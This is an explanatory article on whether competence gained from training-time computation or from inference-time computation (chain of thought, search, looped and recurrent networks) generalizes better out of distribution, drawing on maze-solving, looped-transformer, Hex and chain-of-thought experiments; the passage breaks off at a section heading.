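# Whether training-time and inference-time computation generalize differently out of distribution

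## Two ways to spend computation, and what counts as a new situation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights usually stay fixed and people apply the network to their own inputs, a stage called inference. Training-time compute is the computation used to adjust the weights, and inference-time compute is the computation used to process a particular input during inference.

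A system can owe its competence to training-time or inference-time computation, much as a person can know an answer by heart or work it out. Most adults remember 7 × 8, but they work out 12 × 34 on paper by adding 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next token of a text (a word or part of one), can also do either. It can answer directly, so that 408 is the first thing it writes, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. For a direct answer, the model has only a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. Each token in a chain of thought adds another pass through those layers and records an intermediate result that later passes can use.

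Search is the other common use of inference-time compute. The system generates candidate moves, plans or programs and compares them before choosing one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the language-model methods by where the extra computation goes. Some methods lengthen a single line of reasoning. Others produce many finished answers and pick one by vote or with a scoring program. A third group works with unfinished answers, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. These methods fail in different ways. If a single line of reasoning starts from a misconception, the model can recover only by correcting itself. If a scoring program is flawed, generating more candidates gives it more chances to pick a wrong answer that scores well.

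Developers mostly test their systems on data that resemble the training data, then release them into a world that changes. The experiments that follow all test whether competence gained from training-time computation persists through that change as well as competence gained from inference-time computation.

### Turning slow procedures into fast ones

The two kinds of competence are not separate stocks, because training can convert one into the other. Amortisation means training a network to give at once the answers that a slower procedure would have computed. Beren Millidge's essay *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* puts the contrast in mathematical form. In simplified notation, a system that computes afresh takes the input x and looks for the output with the lowest loss L on that input:

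y\*(x) = the y that minimises L(x, y)

Amortised training looks instead for weights φ that bring the network's output f close to good solutions on average:

φ\* = the φ that minimises the average gap between f(x; φ) and y\*(x), over all x in the training data

Only the formula for amortisation includes the training data. This is the formal reason to suspect that amortised competence does not extend far beyond the situations it was learned from.

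In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny two-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) to multiply two four-digit numbers. Trained on questions and answers alone, it got fewer than 1% of the products right, and so did a twelve-layer version. They then gave the small network examples with the working written out, and deleted a little more of the working at each pass through the data until only the question and answer were left. This network answered directly and got 100% right. They found that it had replaced the long calculation with a short parallel one, in which the first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieved the relevant ones.

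The word "amortise" comes from accounting, where it means to spread a cost over many uses. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) gives an example with invented prices. After 68,000 queries, a system that costs 5,000 units to build and 0.04 per query becomes cheaper overall than one that costs 1,600 to build and 0.09 per query. Such savings push developers towards amortisation for frequent tasks. Most systems that search are hybrids. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched a tree of moves, but a trained network suggested which moves to consider and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

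### Working things out and finding things out

The product of 12 and 34 can be worked out from the question alone, without learning anything more about the world. Other problems depend on a fact that is in neither the model's weights nor the prompt, and for these the kind of inference-time compute matters more than the amount. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) call reasoning and repeated sampling internal because every token comes from the same frozen weights and prompt. Compute is external when an instrument outside the model, such as a test runner or a search engine, observes something and feeds the observation back.

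The comparison used 15 hard programming tasks, one frozen model and an equal budget of tokens. One strategy sampled many programs and used the real test suite to pick the best, so it could fail only when no sample was correct. It levelled off at 86.7%. Another ran each program, showed the model the failing test and asked for a revision, and it reached 100% in all three runs. The gap is real, but it overstates the advantage of the external method, because the same tests supplied both the feedback and the score, and programmers seldom have the final tests while writing code.

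Emadi gives a sharper proof that no amount of internal compute can close some gaps. Suppose two standardised quantities, X and Y, have a correlation of ρ. The data fit a world in which X causes Y exactly as well as one in which Y causes X. If someone then sets X to the value x, the average of Y moves to ρx in the first world and stays at zero in the second. A system that has seen only the correlation must give the same estimate in both worlds, so in one of them its expected squared error is at least (ρx)²/4, however long it computes. A single experiment, or a remembered description of one, would show which world is the real one. The result therefore does not show that language models in general must fail at this, because their training text may already contain the missing fact.

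Game-playing programs don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Their search uses exact rules written by a programmer, which remain correct in any new situation as long as the game stays the same, whereas a chain of thought has no such fixed part.

### Difficulty, structure and opponents

Inputs are in-distribution when they come from the same statistical distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not. The term OOD covers very different problems, and multiplication can illustrate three of them.

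In a difficulty shift, the test problems are the same kind as the training problems but are larger or need more steps. For example, a model trained on four-digit numbers is tested on eight-digit ones. It needs the same method it was supposed to learn in training, but has to apply it for longer.

A structural shift, which can occur at any problem size, breaks a regularity that held throughout training. Suppose no number in the training set contained a zero. The problem 305 × 402 has no more digits than the training problems, but a network that relied on the absence of zeros would get it wrong.

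In an adversarial shift, an opponent chooses inputs to make the system fail, for example by trying thousands of pairs of numbers and submitting only those that produce errors. These inputs can look ordinary. Average accuracy is a poor guide to performance on them, because the opponent only has to find the exceptions.

Real cases can mix the three, and nobody can say with confidence what was left out of the training data for a model trained on much of the internet. Many of the informative experiments therefore use small networks whose complete training data the experimenters chose. Others measure the shift. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a test set of school mathematics questions and scores each training problem by one minus the probability that a test problem has an answer of similar magnitude. A score near one means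 that such answers are rare in the test set.

### The exchange rate in Hex

In familiar situations, training-time and inference-time compute can replace each other at a measurable rate. Andy Jones (2021) measured this rate in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a diamond of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. His agents used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play. A network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses those estimates to explore continuations. Training then pulls the network towards the moves the search favoured, so each round builds some of the search's results into the network.

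The size of the tree is a dial that an experimenter can turn after training. Jones trained with trees of 64 nodes, roughly the number of positions examined per move, and on the 9 × 9 board he tested with anything from 1 node to 512. For a given playing strength, ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times as much compute at test time. Written as a power law,

test-time compute ∝ (training compute)^−1.2

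because the base-10 logarithm of 15 is close to 1.2. These are ratios, and the absolute amounts differ enormously: a tenfold increase in training is a large one-off expense, and a fifteenfold increase in search is a small expense that recurs at every move. Jones's explanation for why substitution works so well is that search has to optimise only the case in front of it, while training has to improve play over the whole distribution of cases.

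All of these agents played on the size of board they had trained on, so the rate was measured in distribution. Jones's own explanation gives a reason to doubt that it holds elsewhere. If training compute helps by improving the average over a distribution, it may help little on a case outside it, and search, which works on the case at hand, should then become more useful. But search could also become less useful, because it relies on the network's estimates of positions. If a strange position makes those estimates wrong, a larger tree may only collect more wrong estimates. Tests of Go and chess networks with and without search show that which effect is stronger can depend on the shift.

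Later figures for language models also cover only familiar situations. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model without trained reasoning would need about ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on certain science and mathematics benchmarks. The estimate is also weakened by comparing models that were trained differently, whereas Jones could vary the inference-time computation of a single Hex agent.

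### Why a fair test is hard

A model learns its way of reasoning in training. Emadi points out that training changes which inference procedures are worth running, so letting an ordinary model write for longer is a different experiment from training a model to use the extra length. Hariri and colleagues add that two published models may differ at once in their training signal, reasoning style, budget and rule for picking an answer. If one model does better in a new situation, any of these differences could be the cause.

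Experimenters can get round this by training two copies of a network themselves, one on worked solutions and one on bare answers. But then the copy that saw the working has had more information, as well as learning to spend more compute. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, worked out how much more. To reach an error rate of ε from answers alone, a learner needs a number of examples that grows as d/ε, where d measures how rich the set of possible rules is. With written steps the number grows as d/I(ε). The quantity I(ε) reflects how readily a wrong rule gives itself away: it is the smallest value, over all rules that err on more than a fraction ε of answers, of

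−log(probability that the rule matches the truth in both steps and answer)

If ε = 0.01 and every such rule would show a wrong step or a wrong answer on half of all problems, then I is about 0.69 and the learner needs about one-seventieth as many examples. Longer computation at inference does not contribute to this reduction.

In the multiplication study, Bai and colleagues also trained a network with no written steps at any stage, adding only a side task of predicting the running sum. It learned to multiply perfectly. The original network therefore failed because it lacked a hint during training, not because it had too few layers.

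The reverse control keeps the extra compute and removes the content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) replaces the chain of thought with rows of dots. With the dots, transformers solved two hard algorithmic tasks that they could not solve when answering immediately, so additional passes can help even when the tokens are meaningless. However, learning to use the dots was difficult and required specially designed training examples.

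The remaining difficulty is accounting for total computation. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts training and sampling in one budget, with about 6ND operations to train a model with N weights on D tokens and 2Nk to draw k samples from it. Under that budget, the best choice is to train on far more data than the usual formulas recommend. The paper measures success by the chance that at least one of the k samples is right, but a user receives only one answer. Emadi uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. Ten cheap candidates include a correct one 89% of the time, but a weak selector returns it in only 58% of cases. Six candidates with a better selector cost slightly less and include a correct one 74% of the time, and the selector returns it in 70% of cases.

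A matched comparison varies inference-time compute while holding the weights, the data or the total compute fixed. Studies repeatedly use five designs, and each leaves some question unanswered.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the dial | The weights | Tree size, number of samples or length of reasoning | Training may have suited the weights to one setting |
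| With and without steps | The problems and the network | Whether training examples include the working | The working adds information as well as compute |
| Filler | The number of extra tokens | Whether those tokens have content | A failure may only mean that filler is hard to learn from |
| Amortised copy | The task and the slow procedure | Whether the system runs the procedure or a network trained on its results | The copy may be poor even in-distribution |
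| Equal budget | Total compute | The split between training and inference | The verdict depends on which costs count and how often people use the system |

### What one might expect

The intuitive argument for computing an answer afresh is that it will reflect the new problem rather than old ones. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, describe models that respond at once as relying on the assumption that training and test data match, and present test-time compute as a remedy for shifts between them. Millidge gives the example of chess, where a search program needs only the rules and a great deal of compute to play arbitrarily well, while an amortised player would first have to see millions of games.

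The opposing argument is that a language model has no explicit rules to follow. It learned to reason from examples, just as it learned to answer directly, and a learned procedure should fail outside the range of its training. On this view, a chain of thought in an unfamiliar situation is just a longer output from a network that was not prepared for that situation.

An experiment from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, supports both expectations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to recover which few of many concepts were active in a network's internal signals. Recovery needs a dictionary that describes how each concept appears in the signal. An amortised encoder identified the concepts in one pass, while a slower algorithm solved each signal from scratch. The researchers tested both under a structural shift, in which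 concepts that had each appeared in training were combined in new ways. Given the true dictionary, the slower algorithm was nearly perfect at every scale tested, while the encoder failed. But when the slower algorithm had to use the dictionary produced by the encoder's training, it failed to close the gap, because many entries pointed in substantially wrong directions.

Inference-time computation can even generalize worse than training-time computation. *Model of Models* (Howell, 2026) compares two systems that learn wave-shaped curves from ten points each. One was an amortised network that produced a finished curve-fitter in a single pass. The other started from a trained initial state and adjusted its weights at test time. When the test waves were taller than any in training, the amortised system's accuracy declined gradually, but the adjusting system diverged, probably because training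 had tuned its starting point for small corrections. Frequency had been constant in training, and both systems failed when it changed, though the adjusting system failed about half as badly. This is a small single-author study of a toy problem, but it is enough to show that computing at test time is not always safer.

Users might also want a system to be predictable as well as robust. Millidge argues that a planner with enough compute can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, whereas an amortised system should stay close to its earlier behaviour, which would make it more predictable even where it is less capable. Predictability matters most in goal misgeneralization, when a system competently pursues the wrong goal, because more capability then makes the failure worse. One reader of Millidge's essay doubted the argument's main support, the regular improvement of networks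 with scale. Those regularities describe performance on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the other distributions a system might meet, let alone measure performance on them.

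## Maze solvers that run for longer than they were trained to

Some networks have a built-in dial for inference-time compute. An ordinary feed-forward network passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent network applies the same block of layers again and again, and the user can choose the number of repetitions after training. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write such a network as

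f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

The function p turns the problem x into an internal state, r is the repeated block, and h turns the last state into an answer. The exponent m counts iterations, so with m = 3 the network computes h(r(r(r(p(x))))). Raising m adds computation without adding or changing weights.

Mazes are a natural test for these networks. The input is a picture with black walls, white passages and coloured pixels for the start and the goal, and the network must return a picture of the same size showing only the route. Each layer combines neighbouring pixels, so information crosses only a few pixels per iteration. A larger maze has longer passages and should need more iterations of the same procedure, so increasing the maze size is almost purely a shift in difficulty.

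In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained recurrent and feed-forward networks of equal depth on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 13 × 13 mazes. These sizes are in pixels and include the walls, so a 9 × 9 maze has only 5 × 5 cells. Only the recurrent networks could run for longer at test time than in training, and five extra iterations improved their accuracy on the larger mazes.

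### Overthinking and how to prevent it

When Bansal and colleagues ran these early networks for many more iterations, accuracy collapsed, a failure they called overthinking. The networks received the maze only at the start, and the researchers proposed that errors build up in the network's state with each iteration until it no longer contains an accurate copy of the maze.

They made two changes. The first, which they call recall, was to feed the original maze x back in at every iteration. The block now receives [φ, x], where φ is the current state, instead of φ alone, so it can restore any information about the maze that the state has lost. To test this, they ran a network for 50 iterations on one maze and then swapped in the state from a different maze. A network with recall still solved the maze in its input. It also recovered after they replaced its whole state with zeros.

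The second change was progressive training, which runs the network for a random number of iterations and then trains it to reach the solution from there in a random number of further iterations. This gives the network practice at improving unfinished and damaged solutions. It also prevents the network from learning a step that works only at, say, the fifth iteration, because the network has no information about how many iterations have passed.

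The networks were trained on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% on average, and networks with recall alone solved 83%. Recurrent networks without recall failed completely, and so did a feed-forward network as deep as 30 iterations of the recurrent one. On 201 × 201 mazes, the best networks solved 74 of 100, and in 20 of the 26 failures only one pixel was wrong. A maze of that size took about 2,000 iterations, the equivalent of 10,004 layers.

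The ability to use extra iterations still came from training. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues favoured quick solutions by penalising later errors more heavily in the training objective. The resulting network solved more than 99% of its training mazes and 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes, but none of the 59 × 59 mazes.

### Larger mazes and different mazes

All of these mazes came from the same kind of generator and were drawn in the same style. They also had exactly one route between any two points, and therefore no loops, and the starting point was always a dead end. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested Bansal's trained network, DT-Net, on mazes in which they separately varied the size, the starting point and the number of loops. They counted a maze as solved only if the output was a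 valid path of the shortest possible length.

They tested mazes of increasing size, with 100 mazes at each step from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. DT-Net solved all of them with 3,000 iterations. Extra iterations usually helped and never reduced accuracy. A second network, PI-Net, had the same number of weights but was trained to reach the same result from different starting states. It did well on smaller mazes and worse above 59 × 59, and increasing its iterations from 1,000 to 3,000 made no difference.

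The researchers then let the starting point have more than one open neighbour. On 9 × 9 mazes, the size used in training, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Running more iterations did not restore the lost accuracy, and the share of failures stayed about the same in larger mazes. Accuracy fell steadily as the start had more passages leading from it, but the errors otherwise had no clear pattern. Some outputs were wrong by a pixel or two, while others were missing large parts of the route.

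To create loops, they opened each wall with a probability p, called the percolation value. DT-Net's accuracy dropped rapidly once p rose above zero. Its output stopped changing after 30 iterations, so running it for longer had no effect. With the same weights, extra iterations had let the network go from solving 9 × 9 mazes to solving 99 × 99 mazes, but they could not make it solve a small maze with a loop. Extra iterations therefore helped with the difficulty shift but not with either structural shift.

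### Filling in dead ends

The method DT-Net appears to have learned would explain its failure on loops. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier analysis of this kind of network, identified the method from pictures of the network's intermediate states. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes the rule as discarding, at each step, every position with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal.

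In a maze without loops, every wrong turn leads to a dead end. The rule removes the last cell of each blocked passage, which makes the cell before it the new dead end, and repeats this back to the junction. Only the route between start and goal is left. A larger maze has longer blocked passages, so the procedure needs more steps, which DT-Net can supply by iterating more.

Every cell on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the rule never removes any of them and the loop stays in the answer. Once the rule has removed all the dead ends, further steps change nothing, so computing for longer cannot make up for using the wrong procedure for the maze.

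Knutson and colleagues wrote dead-end filling as an ordinary program and compared its outputs with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values. The outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including mazes on which dead-end filling gives a wrong answer. Someone who had worked out DT-Net's algorithm could therefore have predicted its errors on loops without running it.

This kind of prediction failed in the starting-point test. Dead-end filling never removes the start, so it works however many passages lead from it, but DT-Net failed on 28% of the test's 9 × 9 mazes. The network had learned something close to dead-end filling, but the two differed in a situation absent from the training data. Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures on mazes with loops, since removing dead ends and finding the shortest route give the same result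 on every training maze.

They also tested whether these networks can run for so long because their internal state settles at a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged, which is a common explanation. PI-Net always settled. DT-Net usually ended up alternating between two states, as it did on 98 of 100 mazes of size 59 × 59, yet it solved more of the large mazes than PI-Net. Settling was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. In practice, a program that waits for the state to stop changing before it reads the answer could wait forever.

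### Retraining on mazes with loops

The obvious remedy for an unfamiliar structure is to include it in training. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with different percolation values, then tested them on 1,000 mazes for each combination of size and percolation value. Raising the training value from 0 to 0.01 greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. Some gain was expected because most of the test mazes contained loops, but it was surprisingly large given how few training examples had them.

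However, the retrained networks were worse at generalizing to larger mazes. Their accuracy declined as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes in either respect, and their outputs no longer matched any algorithm that the researchers could identify. Training on mazes with loops let the networks solve a wider variety of mazes, but their performance was harder to predict and didn't extend to sizes as far beyond the training mazes as it had when they were trained without loops.

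After this training, DT-Net and IT-Net, a recurrent network with a different design, generalized about equally well. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training data mattered more than the model. On mazes with loops, changing the training achieved what no number of iterations could, but it did not give the networks a general method of solving mazes.

Adding harder examples can also steer a network away from the right algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers decide which points in a graph are connected by a chain of links. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this problem when no two connected points are more than 3^L links apart. Training graphs within this limit push the model towards the algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the model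 towards a crude rule based on how many links each point has. Restricting the training data to graphs within the limit also made standard transformers learn the exact algorithm.

### Transformers that loop

Like the maze networks, a looped transformer reuses one block of layers several times before giving its answer. The additional computation happens in its internal state, and the model writes out no intermediate steps.

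Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained such models from scratch on invented facts and then asked questions that chain several facts together, like "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" but with more links. With the same number of loops as in training, the models struggled with chains longer than those they had trained on, but with more loops they could handle longer chains. Among models trained on chains of up to 12 links, one trained with 6 loops reached 14 links and one trained with 8 loops reached 19. Models trained with 4 loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops at inference.

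Overthinking also occurred here. As the number of loops grew, the correct answer's margin over the highest-scoring wrong answer rose to a peak and then declined, for both short and long chains. Feeding the input back in at each loop, which had worked for mazes, did not prevent this. Training with a random number of loops slowed the decline but did not stop it.

In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proved why feeding the input back in (recall) should matter. Under mild assumptions, a looped network without recall has a countable set of fixed points, determined by its weights, and the input can only select one of them. With recall, the fixed point can vary smoothly with the input. When trained to compute the running parity of 32-bit strings and tested on 512 bits, networks without recall scored 0% in every configuration, while the best networks with recall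 approached perfect accuracy.

The theorem concerns where a network ends up after many loops, so it does not contradict Kohli and colleagues' finding that models without recall can extrapolate over a limited number of loops. Labovich also stresses that the conditions for stability are necessary but not sufficient.

A stable state can be wrong. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examines the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), a recurrent network that performs very well on difficult puzzles. HRM can settle on an incorrect answer and stay there, sometimes permanently. It can even fail a puzzle with only one unknown cell. A model that handles long computations may therefore still fail at short ones, and a nearly finished puzzle can be an unfamiliar input.

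### A proved limit on extra loops

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out how far a trained block can extrapolate on the graph-connectivity problem. In one example, a block trained with 3 loops on chains of 4 points identified every connection in chains of 16 points when run for 6 loops. It made mistakes with too few or too many loops.

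For a simplified transformer, they showed that the state after t loops is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

The matrix P describes the direct links in the graph, and raising it to a power spreads that information across more links. Each loop triples the power, so 3 loops give 27 steps of spreading and 6 loops give 729. The matrix E is a uniform background that connects every pair of points equally. Training sets the number γ, which controls how quickly the information about the graph fades into that background.

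A perfect algorithm would have γ = 1. But if the information has not finished spreading by the end of the training loops, the network can reduce its average error with a slight bias towards the background, so training pushes γ a little below 1. This bias does little harm at the training depth, but it compounds as the network runs for more loops. If γ were 0.999, the part of the state that depends on the graph would keep 99% of its strength after 3 loops, 69% after 6 and only 4% after 8. Eventually the background makes unconnected points look connected.

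The network therefore works only within a range of loop counts. With too few loops, information has not spread far enough to find all the true connections, and with too many, the network outputs false ones. Suppose the hardest training graphs need H loops and training uses K. Yang and colleagues proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the guaranteed number of useful loops beyond K grows in proportion to H × 3^(K − H). One more training loop can therefore roughly triple that number.

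In practice, training with more loops can be hard. On a fixed compute budget and from one typical starting point, models with up to 4 training loops reached the best solution, while models with 6 or 8 barely improved. The theorem also assumes a simplified form of attention (the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions), unlimited training data and a symmetric starting point. It proves that a network can learn a procedure that extrapolates but is certain to fail if it runs for too long, though it does not give a loop limit for any practical language model.

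### Where long computations break down

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked inside two looped transformers to find out what goes wrong on very long problems. The models had to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. One model kept its current entity at a single position in the text and updated it at each loop, which worked beyond the maximum training length of 12.

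On inputs of length 30, the same model took the correct next step only 5.5% of the time in the middle of the chain. Replacing its running state with the state from the first 20 tokens of the same problem raised accuracy on those steps to 83.6%, with nothing else in the long input changed. The model could still perform each step, but the longer input had degraded the state the steps acted on.

In the other model, the state could contain an intermediate answer that the model failed to use. After some extra loops, the researchers could read the correct entity out of the state 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for the next step had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a particular pattern of activity to the state raised the score to 0.698. More loops alone did not restore the score, and neither model showed much ability to recover from an error.

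When errors persist, even a low error rate becomes serious. If each step has the same chance h of introducing a first error, the probability of completing K steps correctly is

(1 − h)^K

At an error rate of 1%, this gives 89% for 12 steps and 37% for 100. Liang and colleagues found that the error rate can increase with depth, which makes the decline steeper.

A correct answer to a longer problem is weak evidence on its own that a model has followed the intended steps. In some arithmetic tasks, many different intermediate values lead to the same final answer, so a model can discard part of the information and still be right. Models often extrapolated well on these tasks even though the researchers could recover only weak traces of the early intermediate values. When the arithmetic took remainders after division by a prime number, every distinction mattered to the answer, and the models mostly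 failed to extrapolate. Following a chain of relations also required every distinction, but one model extrapolated in all six versions of that task and the other in three, so discarding information was not the only way to succeed.

### The same training, different results

Looped models can also vary widely between training runs, which averages hide. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. They repeated the training with 32 random seeds. Some looped models extrapolated far beyond the training lengths, while others had similar accuracy on the training lengths but their accuracy collapsed on slightly longer numbers.

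The standard deviation of OOD accuracy between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.087 for models trained with 20 loops and 0.122 for models whose number of loops matched the number of digits. It was 0.009 for ordinary transformers with 3 layers and 0.005 for those with 60. Looped models could extrapolate well, but how well a given run did depended partly on chance. The ordinary transformers varied less largely because they all did badly, with accuracy dropping sharply just beyond the training lengths.

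A developer could not tell from ordinary testing which kind of model they had obtained. Fixing either the initial weights or the order of the training examples did not remove the variation. Increasing the number of training loops raised average accuracy on longer numbers but also widened the differences between runs.

Accuracy also depended heavily on when the models stopped. Models trained with 20 loops got 34.2% of the longer sums right when the researchers used the correct answers to pick the best number of loops for each sum, but only 17.8% when they ran for the 20 loops used in training. Results that assume the best stopping point can therefore greatly overstate the accuracy a user would get.

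Kuo and colleagues traced much of the instability to fixing the number of training loops according to a problem's length. Varying the number of loops at random reduced the differences between runs and made the answers less sensitive to the stopping point. They also used RL to train a component that chose when to stop. Compared with matching loops to length, this raised accuracy on a task involving nested brackets from 66.6% to 97.5% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 33.3 percentage points to 3.6. On a task that required only copying the input, it reduced the standard deviation from 13.2 points to 2.7, but accuracy fell from 68.7% to 43.2% because training had made the models more consistent at a procedure that did not extrapolate.

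## Language models trained with and without written steps

Writing out steps is another way for a model to spend longer on a harder problem. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou compared writing out steps with answering directly on problems longer than any in the training data. They invented Atom-Task, where each problem applies a series of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations reverse the string, swap letters in fixed pairs, write every letter twice, delete adjacent repeats, and move the first letter to the end. For example, starting from αβγ, reversing gives γβα, swapping α with β and γ with δ gives δαβ, and moving the first letter to the end gives αβδ.

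They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, by training it further on new examples. One dataset had 5,000 one-step problems and another 1,666 three-step problems. A third mixed 833 three-step problems with 500 five-step problems that used at most two different operations each. Each dataset contained about 5,000 steps in total. One copy of the model learned to write the result of each operation, and another learned to write only the final string. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems of each length, averaged over three training runs.

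| Training problems | Output | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Written steps | 91.80 | 63.13 | 36.27 | 22.27 |
| One-step | Direct answer | 10.93 | 7.00 | 2.73 | 0.67 |
| Three-step | Written steps | 99.33 | 95.73 | 88.87 | 79.27 |
| Three-step | Direct answer | 75.87 | 30.20 | 11.00 | 5.13 |
| Three- and five-step | Written steps | 100.00 | 97.87 | 94.00 | 90.40 |
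| Three- and five-step | Direct answer | 51.00 | 26.60 | 12.20 | 5.73 |

After training on three-step problems, the model that answered without written steps solved most new three-step problems but only 5.13% of nine-step problems. The model that wrote its steps solved 79.27% of the nine-step problems. Adding some five-step problems to the training data improved the performance of the model that wrote its steps on long problems, but made almost no difference to the other model.

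Another experiment tested new combinations of operations. Each training set excluded one operation from every multi-step problem, so the model saw that operation only on its own. When duplication was excluded, the model with written steps solved 66.7% of nine-step problems, against 3.4% for the direct model. When reversal was excluded, the figures were 87.1% and 5.5%. If the operations in the test problems were chosen at random, about 13% of the nine-step problems would not contain the excluded operation, which is too few to explain the high scores of the model with written steps.

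Accuracy also depended on what the steps contained. In the full format, each step restated the current string and the operations still to come. When Liang, Yuan and Zhou removed this record, average accuracy in the experiments with an excluded operation fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems. The original list of operations was still in the prompt, so the model could often solve short problems without the record, but long problems had more steps at which it could lose track.

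### From single steps to a whole task

Liang, Yuan and Zhou explain these results with a bound on the model's risk, which is its average loss. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step consists of k tokens. Let R_i be the risk on step i when the model starts from the correct result of the previous step, and let B be the largest loss a single token can incur. Then

R(whole task) ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T)

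The risk on the unseen task is at most a constant times the sum of the risks of its individual steps, and the constant does not depend on the number of steps.

The proof is based on the model's first mistake. Until then, the model has written only correct steps, so the single-step risk already covers its input. To write a wrong token, it must have given the right one a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is therefore at least log 2, or (log 2)/k when averaged over the tokens in the step. The resulting loss on the final answer is at most B, and dividing B by (log 2)/k gives the constant.

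This argument does not apply to direct answers, which have no intermediate results to break the task into familiar parts. The bound shows why familiar steps can add up to success on an unfamiliar task, but it is too loose to give a useful estimate of accuracy. If the loss stops growing once the right token's probability falls below 1%, B is about 4.6, and with 20 tokens per step the constant is about 133.

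Limited training data adds to the risk, but sharing one model between all the steps reduces this effect. With T steps and n training examples for each, the part of the bound due to limited data grows in proportion to √(T/n), so quadrupling the number of steps only doubles it.

All this assumes that the single steps come from the same distribution in training and in the task. If they do not, the sum in the bound gains an extra term:

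disc(D_1, Q_1) + disc(D_2, Q_2) + … + disc(D_T, Q_T)

Here Q_i is the distribution of step i in training, and D_i is its distribution in the task. Disc is the largest difference in risk between the two distributions that any model of the given type could have. Even if the task as a whole is new, disc therefore adds nothing to the bound when each step has the same distribution as in training.

The proof also assumes that the loss has an upper limit, that the training examples are independent, and that the model always writes its most likely token. Each intermediate state must contain everything the next step needs, which is why the missing record mattered. The analysis covers training on labelled steps, but not search or reasoning learned from reward. It also does not guarantee that the model will recover after its first mistake.

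### Why nine steps went worse than expected

The model trained on one-step problems did much worse on long problems than its results on short ones would suggest. It solved 91.8% of three-step problems. If each step had the same independent chance of success, the model would solve about 77% of nine-step problems (0.918³), but it solved 22.27%.

Dependence between errors cannot explain the difference. The chance that at least one of nine steps fails is at most nine times the average failure rate per step, however the errors are related. With a failure rate of 2.8% per step, that limit is 25%. Even with a rate of 8.2%, the failure rate for entire three-step problems, the limit would be 74%, which is below the model's 78% failure rate on nine-step problems. Individual steps were therefore probably harder for the model in longer problems.

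One likely reason is that the training data contained only one-step problems, so the model had no training in copying the remaining operations or continuing to the next one. A nine-step problem requires both from the start. The strings may also have been unfamiliar, because a long chain can produce strings unlike the inputs of one-step problems. For example, three duplications make a string eight times as long. In terms of the bound, the intermediate states D_i differed from the training inputs Q_i.

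The results from the model trained on three-step problems support this explanation. Its training data contained about the same number of single steps, but many of them started from the result of an earlier operation, and it solved 79.27% of nine-step problems. Its three-step accuracy would predict 98% if errors were independent, so the three-step training only partly fixed the problem. An experimenter could test whether the lists or the strings caused more errors by starting the model from correct intermediate states taken from long chains and scoring one step at a time.

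### When writing steps makes answers worse

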